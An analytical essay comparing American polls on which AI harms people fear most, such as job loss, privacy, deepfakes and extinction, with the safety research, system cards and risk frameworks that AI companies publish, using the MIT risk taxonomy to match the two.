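# What the public fears from AI and what AI companies publish research on

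## The two sides of the comparison and a common list of harms

In June 2026, 71% of American adults said in a Pew Research Center survey that they expected artificial intelligence (AI) to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next twenty years (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*). *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) sorted the safety papers of three leading AI companies into eleven categories, none of which concerns jobs.

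The contrast is a good way to introduce the subject, but it doesn't measure it well. Delaney and colleagues set out to study research on large-scale accidents and misuse, so unemployment was outside their scope from the start. The Pew figure measures what people predict, and someone who predicts fewer jobs may welcome that rather than fear it.

In this debate, "AI companies" are the firms that train the most capable general-purpose models, chiefly Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta. Their safety publications deal mostly with training methods, the inner workings of models and catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means mass death or comparable damage, for instance from AI-aided biological weapons or AI systems that escape human control. People who answer polls worry more about everyday harms that reach them through ordinary use of AI, such as fraud, lost privacy or a lost job. The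 gap between the two sides depends a good deal on which company documents one reads and how pollsters word their questions.

### What the companies publish

Company researchers write papers mainly for other researchers and post them on the company's website or on a preprint server, where scientists share work before peer review. A paper is good evidence that somebody at the company spent time on a question and that the company allowed the results to be published. The lack of a paper is much weaker evidence that nobody worked on the question. Delaney and colleagues say a company might keep safety work to itself because the results could help a competitor build a better model or have implications for national security, or because staff don't want the chore of writing them up.

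A system card is the document a company publishes with a new model to report its tests and safeguards. It developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. According to *Knowledge Cards* (2026), model cards were meant to explain a model's intended use, its known limitations and how well it performs for different groups of people, and system cards extended the practice to the risks of deployment. OpenAI and Anthropic call the document a "system card", while Google calls it a "model card". According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), Meta has used "system card" for 22 explanations of systems behind Facebook and Instagram, such as the ones that rank posts.

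Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers seven areas:

- catastrophic risks under the company's safety framework
- cyberattacks
- harmful requests, including tests on child safety and self-harm
- the safety of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer
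- alignment, or whether the model acts as its developers and users intend
- the welfare of the model itself
- its general capabilities

Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house and brought in outside evaluators for some. Some of this work also falls under the company's framework for complying with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models. A system card therefore shows what a company thinks it must check before release, whether from its own judgement or because a regulator expects it.

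Few members of the public will read a 200-page card, so Anthropic (2026) posts a condensed summary of each one. OpenAI published a similar summary for GPT-6 Astra, which covers two everyday matters, how the model handles requests to commit fraud and how it treats users under 18.

The third kind of document is the safety framework, a company's published policy naming the severe risks it tracks and the capability levels that trigger safeguards. OpenAI published an early version of its framework in December 2023, and AI developers agreed to publish such policies at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The most obvious readers are governments and rival developers. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* that companies may also publish these policies in the hope of avoiding outside regulation.

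A framework is a company's most direct statement of which extreme risks it puts first, but it reveals little about lesser harms. The threshold for "extreme" is high. OpenAI's 2025 version defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company may still study harms that its framework leaves out. In one outline of its practices, Anthropic tied its framework to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and to AI that does AI research by itself, and listed discrimination, child safety and election integrity among the risks it studies elsewhere.

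The type of document counted can decide the result of a comparison. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger set of company and university papers but leaves out system cards. Under that rule, a company scores zero on a harm if it tests for it at every release but never writes a paper about it.

### Safety and ethics as separate communities

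The word "safety" in these documents reflects the history of the AI safety community. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace that community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could cause a catastrophe. Roytburg and Miller describe how this concern led to technical research on making AI systems robust and keeping them to their intended goals. The AI ethics community draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of technology, and it studies bias, accountability and transparency in systems already in use.

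The two groups rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, used a language model to grade about 3,500 papers on how much each engages with the other field or combines the concerns of both. About 95% did little of either. The grading was rough, and the researchers' own scores on a sample at first agreed only modestly with the model's, but the 95% share is large enough that the overall finding can hold despite a fair amount of error.

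Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that labour conditions feature much more prominently in ethics research than in safety research, and that ethics research also covers people's emotional over-reliance on AI and data collection without consent. So several of the public's main worries fall under ethics, a label the companies' documents don't carry. Roytburg and Miller counted 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety, so if company output leans heavily towards safety, it differs from the conference literature. The companies' system cards are themselves descended from the model card, which came out of ethics research.

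### What a poll records

Pollsters who ask about AI harms usually name one harm at a time and ask how worried the respondent is. A harm's concern rating is the share of people who say they are worried about it. Respondents can report any number of worries, so one person may be very concerned about privacy, deepfakes, unemployment and human extinction. Issue salience, by contrast, is how high a subject ranks when people must choose among all the problems they care about, so that AI competes with prices, crime and health care. In principle, a harm could worry four in five people and still be hardly anyone's first priority. A high concern rating shows that a worry is widespread, but not whether people would give up anything to have the problem solved. This difference matters a great deal when someone cites a poll as a reason to move research money.

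### The MIT risk taxonomy

To compare a poll item with a research paper, someone has to judge whether both concern the same harm, and shared wording is not reliable evidence that they do. "Privacy" may refer to protection from a chatbot that leaks personal details from its training data, or to freedom from government surveillance. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gives that example as a reason for building a common list, now usually called the MIT risk taxonomy.

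They built it from 74 documents (as of the 2026 edition) that classify the risks of AI, which they found by searching the literature and asking experts for suggestions. From these they copied out 1,725 separate risks, keeping the original terms. They then tried to sort the risks into a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues, which has six broad areas. When risks did not fit, they changed the categories and sorted again, until the taxonomy could hold all the relevant ones. The risks that most often did not fit were failures of AI systems themselves, security attacks on those systems, and failures of governance such as a reckless race between developers, so the original taxonomy had no proper place for much of the safety community's core subject matter.

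The finished taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues could place 87% of the risks in it; the rest were too vague or not really risks. The table gives examples from each domain and shows where five harms that pollsters commonly ask about would go.

| Domain | Examples of subdomains | Common poll item |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination (1.1); exposure to toxic content (1.2) | |
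| 2. Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy (2.1); attacks on AI systems (2.2) | Lost privacy (2.1) |
| 3. Misinformation | False or misleading information (3.1); loss of consensus reality (3.2) | False information (3.1) |
| 4. Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation and surveillance at scale (4.1); cyberattacks and weapons (4.2); fraud and scams (4.3) | Impersonation (4.3) |
| 5. Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use (5.1); loss of human agency (5.2) | Weaker human ties (5.1) |
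| 6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Inequality and decline in employment quality (6.2); environmental harm (6.6) | Job losses (6.2) |
| 7. AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals (7.1); dangerous capabilities (7.2); lack of interpretability (7.4) | |

The category numbers here follow the paper. They are different on the project's public page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, where fraud is 4.2 and weapons 4.3, so readers comparing the two sources can easily confuse these categories.

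Once a poll item is assigned to a subdomain, we can look for papers, system card tests and framework thresholds that the companies have published on that subdomain. Some items are easier to place than others. Impersonation is the easiest, because the definition of 4.3 mentions posing as a trusted person for money. Job loss goes under 6.2, which covers automation and worse working conditions, though the case of an illustrator whose style a model can copy belongs under 6.3, the devaluation of human effort. False information is harder to place because 3.1 covers falsehoods that an AI system produces or spreads inadvertently, 4.1 covers deliberate propaganda, and a respondent who says "very concerned" has not said which she means. Weaker human relationships fit worst, because the taxonomy mentions them as one result of relying too much on AI, while a person may fear for friendship in general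 without thinking that anyone in particular relies on a chatbot.

None of the five items falls in domain 7, where research on alignment and on the inner workings of models fits most naturally. The companies' research is also hard to sort, because the categories that Delaney and colleagues used are mostly names of techniques. The largest, "enhancing human feedback", covers better ways of training models on people's judgements. The same technique can stop a chatbot from insulting its users today (1.2) and may later help people supervise systems more capable than themselves (7.1). A coder who files all such papers under 7.1 will therefore find a wider gap between public and company priorities than one who also counts the everyday benefits.

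Other researchers have already used the taxonomy as a common reference. Coggins and colleagues compared OpenAI's framework with the taxonomy's 24 subdomains. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate all 24. Researchers at MIT and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to a set of taxonomies that includes AI risks, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

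The list still reflects what people writing risk frameworks in English thought worth including, and nobody asked the public to help compile it. Slattery and colleagues do not estimate how likely or severe any of the risks is, and they have not yet tested whether outsiders would sort new risks the same way.

### Worry, output, harm and money

Polls measure public worry, and paper counts measure published output. Neither measures how much harm AI does or how much money companies spend on preventing it, though these quantities matter at least as much.

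Saeri and colleagues asked their panel for the probability that each risk would turn catastrophic within five years. They describe the answers as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", so their ratings cannot substitute for data on actual harm. Measuring harm requires records of AI in use. Slattery and colleagues found that the frameworks they reviewed place 62% of risks after deployment and 13% before it. The companies hold most of the evidence from after deployment, including conversation logs and safety incident reports. Strauss and colleagues wrote in 2025 that independent researchers had to rely on patchy incident databases, old or heavily aggregated chat records, and their own tests of public models.

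A count of papers doesn't measure spending, because it gives a short note by two people the same weight as a project that took forty people a year. Strauss and colleagues adjusted for shared authorship, so a company with two of a paper's four authors gets credit for half a paper, but this doesn't show how much the work cost. A team that finds and bans scammers could cost more than a team that studies the inside of models, and publish nothing.

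Some subjects are also easier to publish than others. Delaney and colleagues note that research on the inner workings of models is fairly unproblematic to release, while some work on resisting attacks is safer to keep private because attackers would learn how to get past the defences. A count of papers will therefore tend to overstate how much of the first kind of research companies do relative to the second.

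## Polls that ask people to rate AI harms

Pollsters have asked Americans many questions about AI in 2026, but few of the questions measure which harms worry people most. Pollsters usually ask whether people are more concerned or more excited about AI, or ask them for a forecast, most often about jobs. Only some have asked people to rate their concern about enough harms to produce a ranking. All of the pollsters below surveyed people in the United States, so we can't tell from their results whether people in other countries would rank the harms the same way.

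### Mood and forecasts in 2026

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults from June 22 to 28, 2026, and asked how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. McClain and Park report that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In the same survey, 71% expected fewer jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64% in 2024.

In the Gallup and Bentley University poll reported in *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of respondents said AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% over the same year, close to the 40% recorded in 2023. The largest group (52%) still thinks AI does equal amounts of harm and good.

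Fox News came closer to a list of harms by asking registered voters whether AI helps or hurts various parts of life. *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 63% of the 1,001 voters polled on April 17–20 said AI hurts people's privacy, while 13% said it helps. On job creation, 56% said it hurts and 21% said it helps, and on the national economy, 42% said it hurts and 27% said it helps. These answers are judgements about AI's effects, and a voter can believe that AI hurts privacy without worrying about it.

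Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 1,397 adults by telephone in March and found that 80% were concerned about AI (38% "very" and 42% "somewhat"). This result is compatible with Pew's much lower figure of 52%. Quinnipiac asked about concern and excitement in separate questions, so a person with mixed feelings counts as concerned. Pew asked people to weigh one against the other and offered a middle answer, which more than a third chose.

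Quinnipiac also found that 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025. Its question gave no time limit, while Pew asked about the next twenty years and Gallup about the next ten, so the three percentages aren't directly comparable. But all three pollsters found more pessimism about jobs than in their previous surveys, which is better evidence of a real change than any one poll would be.

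Privacy is the other subject on which large majorities expect AI to make things worse. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure and 3% expected it to make it more secure (*Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure*, 2026). In the same survey, about two-thirds thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% thought it was advancing too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Among people who never use chatbots, the most common major reasons for not using them, after lack of interest, were worries about data privacy and accuracy.

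People are much less worried about themselves than about the country. In Quinnipiac University's poll, 70% of respondents expected fewer job opportunities, but only 30% of employed respondents were concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete (up from 21% a year earlier). Similarly, 30% of voters in Fox's poll said AI hurts their own lives, and 43% said it makes no difference to them. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 adults in October 2025 how risky AI will be. For society, 49% chose one of the two highest risk ratings, but only 24% did so for themselves. Answers to poll items about "job loss" that don't specify whose job probably reflect people's fears for others as much as for themselves.

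### Lists of harms from 2025 and 2026

Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026), which surveyed 1,519 people and came out in May, has some of the highest concern ratings of the year. It found that 86% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about misinformation in AI output, 82% about job loss and 81% about bias. These figures include people who were only somewhat concerned. For misinformation, that group was 28% of respondents, and without them the figure is 58%.

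YouGov's *AI* (2026) used a longer list of 15 possible results of AI. It surveyed 1,099 adult citizens online between March 31 and April 2, and asked each person how concerned they were about the possibility of AI leading to each of ten results chosen at random from the list. About 730 people therefore rated each item, so the margin of error per item is wider than the 3.8 points YouGov gives for the full sample. Misleading video and audio deepfakes ranked first, with 63% very concerned, followed by a decline of human oversight in decision-making (57%), political propaganda (56%), the erosion of privacy (54%) and the manipulation of human behaviour (53%). The replacement of human jobs ranked eleventh at 45%, just above the creation of harmful weapons at 44%, and the reinforcement of societal biases ranked last at 37%.

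The order changes if we add the people who were somewhat concerned. Deepfakes and privacy then tie for first at 81%, jobs move up to eighth at 76%, and propaganda drops from third to joint tenth at 74%. Every item now scores between 65% and 81%. With a spread that narrow and about 730 answers per item, a difference of two or three places in the middle of the list means little. The gap between deepfakes at the top and bias at the bottom is large by either measure.

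YouGov asked about human extinction in a separate question. It found that 18% of respondents were very concerned that AI would cause the end of the human race, and another 27% were somewhat concerned. The share who were very concerned was more than twice as high for each of the leading items on the main list.

A few weeks earlier, between February 18 and March 1, YouGov ran a larger survey, *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), which asked 2,177 adult citizens to rate the effects of technology in general. According to YouGov's article on the results, 84% were very or somewhat concerned about misinformation and 83% about personal privacy, and 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Respondents could have had social media, smartphones or nuclear weapons in mind, so these figures don't measure concern about AI specifically.

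The technology survey is still useful as a baseline. Concern about privacy was about the same whether YouGov asked about technology (83%) or AI (81%). But 76% were very or somewhat concerned about AI's "replacement of human jobs", compared with 62% for technology's effect on "the job market". Some of that difference must come from the wording, since "replacement" implies a bad outcome. But it is plausible that many Americans were already worried about privacy and extended that worry to AI, while their worry about jobs is more specific to AI.

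AI companies also run polls. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in November and December 2025 for its Anthropic Public Record series. It asked them to mark which of 20 possible harms worried them and to rate each of those on a five-point scale, and it counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried". The most common worries were job loss (64%), cognitive dependency, where people become unable to think for themselves (56%), and misinformation (52%). Job loss ranked first in every state, and The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* adds that worry about it rises with education.

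Anthropic sells AI to employers, so it has an interest in how such results look, but a company trying to make itself look good would be unlikely to put job loss at the top. Anthropic's percentages are lower than Verasight's or YouGov's even though it also counted mild worry, probably because of the format. People more readily pass over an item on a list of 20 than answer "not concerned" when asked directly about a harm, so the 64% doesn't contradict Verasight's 82%.

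The longest descriptions of harms come from a small study for the organisation Clearer Thinking. In *What’s scaring people about AI*, Travis M. reports that 403 people rated 16 concerns in October 2025, from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). They saw one concern at a time, in random order, with information about it. Misinformation (including deepfakes), the use of AI for scams or manipulation, and its use for authoritarian control rated clearly higher than nearly all the others. Job elimination came fourth and concentration of power fifth.

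Superintelligence, an AI that far surpasses people and might harm them, ranked thirteenth. However, the concerns below the top three had very similar average scores and their confidence intervals often overlapped, so the study does not prove that the public ranks superintelligence far below job losses. The suffering of AI systems was the only clear outlier at the bottom and the only concern to average below the midpoint of the scale.

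The descriptions that participants read may have influenced how they ranked the harms. The one on scams mentioned criminals who clone a child's voice and call the parents for money, which is more alarming than the word "fraud". Travis M. reports that participants' general concern about AI did not rise after they read all 16 descriptions. This is some evidence that the descriptions did not inflate overall concern, but they could still have affected the ranking. The sample was also small, with 403 participants recruited through an online platform.

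Reuters and Ipsos also used a list when they polled 4,446 adults in August 2025. The list included job loss, political chaos, AI replacing in-person relationships, military uses and electricity consumption. Davis (2025) reports in *Over 70% of Americans Fear AI Replacing Jobs* that more than 70% were concerned about jobs, but that jobs were not the top concern.

### Pew's survey of the public and AI experts

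The best comparison of the public with AI experts is older than all of these polls. Pew surveyed 5,410 adults from August 12 to 18, 2024, and 1,013 AI experts from August 14 to October 31, and published both sets of results in April 2025 in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025). Pew recruits its public panel from randomly chosen home addresses and weights the answers to match the adult population. It found the experts by listing the authors and speakers at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and did not weight their answers because nobody knows the makeup of the full population of AI experts.

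About two-thirds of these experts worked at a college or university, 21% worked at a private company, and 40% were students (many both worked and studied). Their answers are therefore a poor guide to what Anthropic or OpenAI employees think.

Pew asked both groups the same question, "When it comes to artificial intelligence (AI), how concerned are you about...", followed by seven harms in random order. The table shows the combined share of people who answered "extremely" or "very" concerned. Pew rounds each share before publishing it, so a total may be off by a point.

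| Harm | Public | AI experts | Public minus experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI being used to impersonate people | 78% | 65% | +13 |
| Misuse of people's personal information by AI | 70% | 59% | +11 |
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% | −4 |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% | +6 |
| AI leading to less connection between people | 57% | 37% | +20 |
| AI leading to job loss | 56% | 25% | +31 |
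| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% | 0 |

The public and the experts are most concerned about the same three harms, so they agree more than the usual account of a fearful public and relaxed experts suggests. The experts are slightly more worried than the public about inaccurate information. The public is most concerned about impersonation, with 49% extremely concerned, nine points more than for the next harm.

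The large disagreements are over jobs and human connection, and they seem to have different causes. Experts have less reason to worry about job losses because a smaller share of them expects any. In the same surveys, 39% of experts thought AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 64% of the public. Only 7% of the experts were extremely concerned about job loss, although another 35%, not shown in the table, were "somewhat" concerned.

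The public and the experts make similar forecasts about human connection. When Pew asked how AI would affect personal relationships over the next twenty years, 47% of the public and 43% of the experts expected the effect to be negative. (Pew put this question to half of each sample, so the expert figure rests on 484 people.) Yet the experts are much less likely to call themselves very concerned about this damage. Perhaps they think it will be mild, or that the benefits will outweigh it, but we can't tell which from Pew's figures.

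Experts are calmer about AI than the public, and only a little of that difference can be because 74% of the expert sample was male. Men are less wary of AI than women in both groups, but even among women experts, 24% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 46% of men in the general public.

Pew did not include weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over AI in its list of concerns. The closest it came was asking separately how likely AI is to "cause major harm to humans" in the next twenty years. Among the public, 35% said this was extremely or very likely, compared with 20% of the experts. But "major harm" could mean almost anything, including mass unemployment, and Pew asked how likely it was, not how much it worried people. The survey is therefore good evidence of how the public ranks everyday harms against each other, but provides hardly any evidence of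 how it would rank them against the catastrophic risks that AI companies emphasise.

### The harms that recur

The table below lists up to five of the highest-rated harms in each poll. The percentages depend on which answers each pollster counted as worried, so comparing the order of harms across rows is safer than comparing the percentages.

| Poll | What the figures count | Highest-rated harms |
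|---|---|---|
| Verasight, May 2026 | At least somewhat concerned | Misinformation (86%), job loss (82%), bias (81%) |
| Fox News (Balara), April 2026 | Say AI hurts this | Privacy (63%), job creation (56%), national economy (42%), people's daily lives (38%), US competitiveness (32%) |
| YouGov, March–April 2026 | Very concerned | Deepfakes (63%), less human oversight (57%), political propaganda (56%), privacy (54%), manipulation (53%) |
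| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | At least somewhat worried | Job loss (64%), cognitive dependency (56%), misinformation (52%) |
| Clearer Thinking (Travis M.), October 2025 | Average score | Misinformation, scams and manipulation, authoritarian control, job loss, concentration of power |
| Pew public (McClain and colleagues), August 2024 | Extremely or very concerned | Impersonation (78%), data misuse (70%), inaccurate information (66%), people not understanding AI (58%), less human connection (57%) |
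| Pew experts (McClain and colleagues), August–October 2024 | Extremely or very concerned | Inaccurate information (70%), impersonation (65%), data misuse (59%), bias (55%), people not understanding AI (52%) |

False information ranks near the top whenever a poll includes it, but the polls ask about two different harms. Pew and Verasight asked about AI giving people wrong answers, which belongs under 3.1 in the MIT risk taxonomy. YouGov's deepfakes item and the Clearer Thinking item are mostly about people using AI to deceive others, which is closer to 4.1. Both harms rank high, so the general finding is solid, but it would be wrong to cite the Clearer Thinking result as evidence that people want chatbots to make fewer mistakes.

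Impersonation and fraud rank high when a poll names them. They came first in Pew's survey and second in the Clearer Thinking study. YouGov instead used the phrase "the facilitation of criminal activities", which ranked fourteenth out of 15, with 18% of respondents unsure. This vaguer phrase probably brought no particular crime to mind. I doubt that Americans stopped worrying about voice clones between 2024 and 2026.

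Privacy ranks near the top in every poll that includes it. It came first in Fox's poll, second among the public in Pew's and fourth in YouGov's. Clearer Thinking's poll had no separate item for privacy, but its item on authoritarian control covers government surveillance.

Job loss is the hardest harm to rank. It came first in Anthropic's poll, second in Verasight's, fourth in the Clearer Thinking study, sixth of seven in Pew's poll and eleventh of 15 in YouGov's. Timing may explain part of this variation, since Pew asked in 2024 and pessimism about jobs has grown since, but it can't explain the low rank in YouGov's poll, which is more recent than Anthropic's. The polls show that most Americans expect AI to lead to job losses and that a large share are worried about this, but they don't show that it is the public's greatest fear.

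Worry about human relationships also depends on how a poll describes the harm. In Pew's survey of the public, 57% were worried about "less connection between people", and 47% of YouGov's respondents were very concerned about fewer face-to-face interactions. When Clearer Thinking asked about bonds with AI companions, they ranked 15th of 16 items. People seem to worry more about everyone drifting apart than about somebody falling in love with a chatbot.

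Several harms rate highly in the one or two polls that list them. Cognitive dependency ranked second on Anthropic's list and less human oversight ranked second on YouGov's, but neither was among Pew's seven items. Authoritarian control ranked third in Clearer Thinking's poll, and YouGov's nearest equivalent, more powerful surveillance states, ranked sixth. A high rating shows that people recognise a harm as a worry once they read it, but they might not have named it themselves.

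Electricity, for example, is missing from both YouGov's AI list and Pew's, and Travis M. names the energy use of data centres among the subjects the Clearer Thinking study left out. But RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports a poll that asked people for their single biggest concern as AI improves, in which 29% chose higher electricity costs, 24% chose blackouts and 21% chose job loss. The same poll asked about a data centre that would add $50 to monthly energy prices, which may have made people think of electricity. But Quinnipiac University also found that 65% would oppose an AI data centre in their community, and 72% of those opponents picked electricity costs as a reason from a list of three.

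### Trends, age and party

Pew has asked its question about concern and excitement every year since 2021, which makes it the best measure of change. The share of respondents more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in December 2022, then jumped to 52% by the summer of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. It has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

The overall share stayed flat, but McClain and Park found that it rose among adults under 30, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, and fell among those aged 50 to 64, from 59% to 47%. Adults under 30 started out as the least worried group and are now close to the over-65s, who are at 59%. They are also more pessimistic about work, with 73% expecting fewer jobs, up from 61% in 2024.

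Gallup found the same shift among the young, with 47% of adults under 30 saying AI does more harm than good, up from 27% in 2024. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, people aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to see a high risk to society (57%, against 44% of those over 65). The pattern is weaker for general concern. Quinnipiac found that 35% of Generation Z and 39% of baby boomers were very concerned about AI, a difference too small to mean much, though the younger group was clearly more pessimistic about jobs (81% against 66%). When YouGov asked people to pick words for their feelings about AI, 39% of adults under 30 chose "concerned", compared with 53% of those over 65. Young Americans have certainly become more negative about AI, but it is less clear that they are now more worried than older Americans.

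The evidence on party is also mixed. In October 2025, Eom and colleagues found almost no difference in the share who saw a high risk to society (49% of Democrats, 47% of Republicans), and Travis M. found that political views did not predict overall concern. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned. The questions differed, so these results don't prove that a partisan divide opened over the winter.

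Polls that repeated a question give firmer evidence that the parties are moving apart. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did, while the overall figure had barely changed. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly. Two years earlier, there was no meaningful gap between the parties on that question.

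When people of different parties disagree about particular harms, they tend to disagree on issues that already divide the parties. In the Clearer Thinking study, more conservative participants were somewhat less worried about inequality and discrimination, but political views made no notable difference to the other 14 concerns. YouGov's survey on technology in general found a similar split, with 70% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans concerned about technology's effect on economic inequality.

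## How question wording and competing issues change the ranking

The polls above mostly asked people to rate harms one at a time or tick them on a list. Pollsters have also asked people to pick the worst of several dangers, talk about AI in their own words, and rank AI against issues such as the economy and health care. These formats produce different rankings, and the rank of human extinction changes the most. Between 4% and 76% of Americans seem to fear or expect extinction from AI, depending on the question.

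### Rating one danger at a time

In April 2023, YouGov checked whether its question about extinction exaggerated people's fears. It had asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. But those people had first read a question that mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity". For a second poll, of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov moved that question later, asked about eight other possible causes of extinction, and let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity. Again, 46% were concerned. In April 2026, the figure was 45%. An earlier YouGov article reported that this concern rose after March 2025, but it hasn't grown over the three years as a whole.

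The second poll also exposed a flaw in ratings. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it asked about specific causes, 46% were concerned about AI ending the human race and 66% about nuclear weapons. Anyone who fears extinction by a particular cause logically also fears extinction, so the first figure should be at least as high as the other two.

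Concern about job loss was also higher when the question named AI as the cause. *AI Is Colliding With America’s Affordability Crisis*, from Blue Rose Research, a firm that tests which messages raise support for Democrats, includes a March 2026 survey of 6,594 people. It found that 52% were concerned that they or a family member would lose a job in the next year, while 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI. Naming a cause seems to make a danger easier to imagine, so when a survey asks people to rate a list of specific dangers, some of the concern it measures probably comes from naming them.

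Small changes in wording can have a large effect on the results. On one slide, Blue Rose Research reported that 44% of respondents were optimistic about the "future development" of AI, but 18% were optimistic about its long-term impact on "society as a whole".

### Choosing the likeliest causes of extinction

AI ranks much lower when people have to choose among threats. In August, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 adult citizens to choose up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first at 55%, followed by climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and a meteor or asteroid (22%). "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth at 16%, about the same as volcanoes and tsunamis.

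In the 2023 poll, where people judged each cause separately, 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to end the human race. Also in 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked people for the single most likely cause, and 4% chose AI, according to AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022, updated until 2024). These results are compatible, since someone can think that AI might end humanity but that nuclear war is more likely to. Campaigners and sceptics can still quote whichever figure suits their case.

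Asking people for a probability doesn't help much. AI Impacts lists one 2023 poll in which the median answer for extinction from AI within a hundred years was 1%, and another in which the median for extinction by 2100 was 15%. The poll with the 1% median gave people six options. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), AI Impacts' summary of the same polls, concludes that true attitudes "must be much lower than 15%" because people see several other risks as bigger. That doesn't quite follow, because the probabilities people give for different disasters needn't be consistent. A simpler explanation is that most people have never worked out a number and are influenced by the options they are given.

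People also seem willing to call many things likely. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 adults for Yahoo, reported by Android Central, most people thought AI would destroy humanity one day, and 61% said it was likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A person could believe both, but majorities for both suggest that many respondents hadn't thought either claim through.

### The AI Policy Institute's polls

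Some of the highest figures for fear of an AI catastrophe come from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that argues for regulation. Its August 2023 press release, *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, announced the institute and its first poll, a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters conducted in July. The headline finding was that 83% of voters believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. According to the release, the field needed an organisation to "both gauge and shape public opinion on the issues".

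Further down, the release gives 86% for the same finding, which matches the answers that AI Impacts lists: 28% thought such an event extremely likely, 25% very likely and 33% somewhat likely, while 7% thought it not at all likely. AIPI doesn't explain the 83%, which its home page still displayed in 2026. Counting only those who answered "extremely" or "very" likely gives 53%. The statement also didn't define a catastrophic event, so a respondent could have had a plane crash in mind.

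The answer scale probably raised AIPI's numbers too. In the same poll, 76% were at least somewhat concerned about AI as a threat to the existence of the human race, 30 points more than YouGov had found in April 2023. As AI Impacts reports it, AIPI's options were "extremely", "very", "somewhat" and "not at all", while YouGov's were "very", "somewhat", "not very" and "not at all". A person with only a slight worry can choose "not very" on YouGov's scale but has to choose "somewhat" or "not at all" on AIPI's. The scale doesn't explain all 30 points, because AIPI surveyed only voters and asked about "a threat" to humanity's existence, which is a weaker claim than YouGov's wording about AI causing its end.

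The wording of the AI Policy Institute's survey of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, 2026 is easier to check because *AI Toplines* (2026) prints the questions in full. Voters agreed by 86% to 6% that "There should be a guaranteed “off switch” for the most powerful AI systems," and by 82% to 8% that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. A third item stated that "there is a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, and 84% agreed.

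All three items are likely to exaggerate support. People tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, and an off switch sounds like it has no downside. The third item states the danger as fact and then asks about the remedy, so anyone who doubts the danger but likes the remedy has no good answer. In its report on the survey, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute says it used balanced framing and no "advocacy-push items", but the loss-of-control statement doesn't fit that description.

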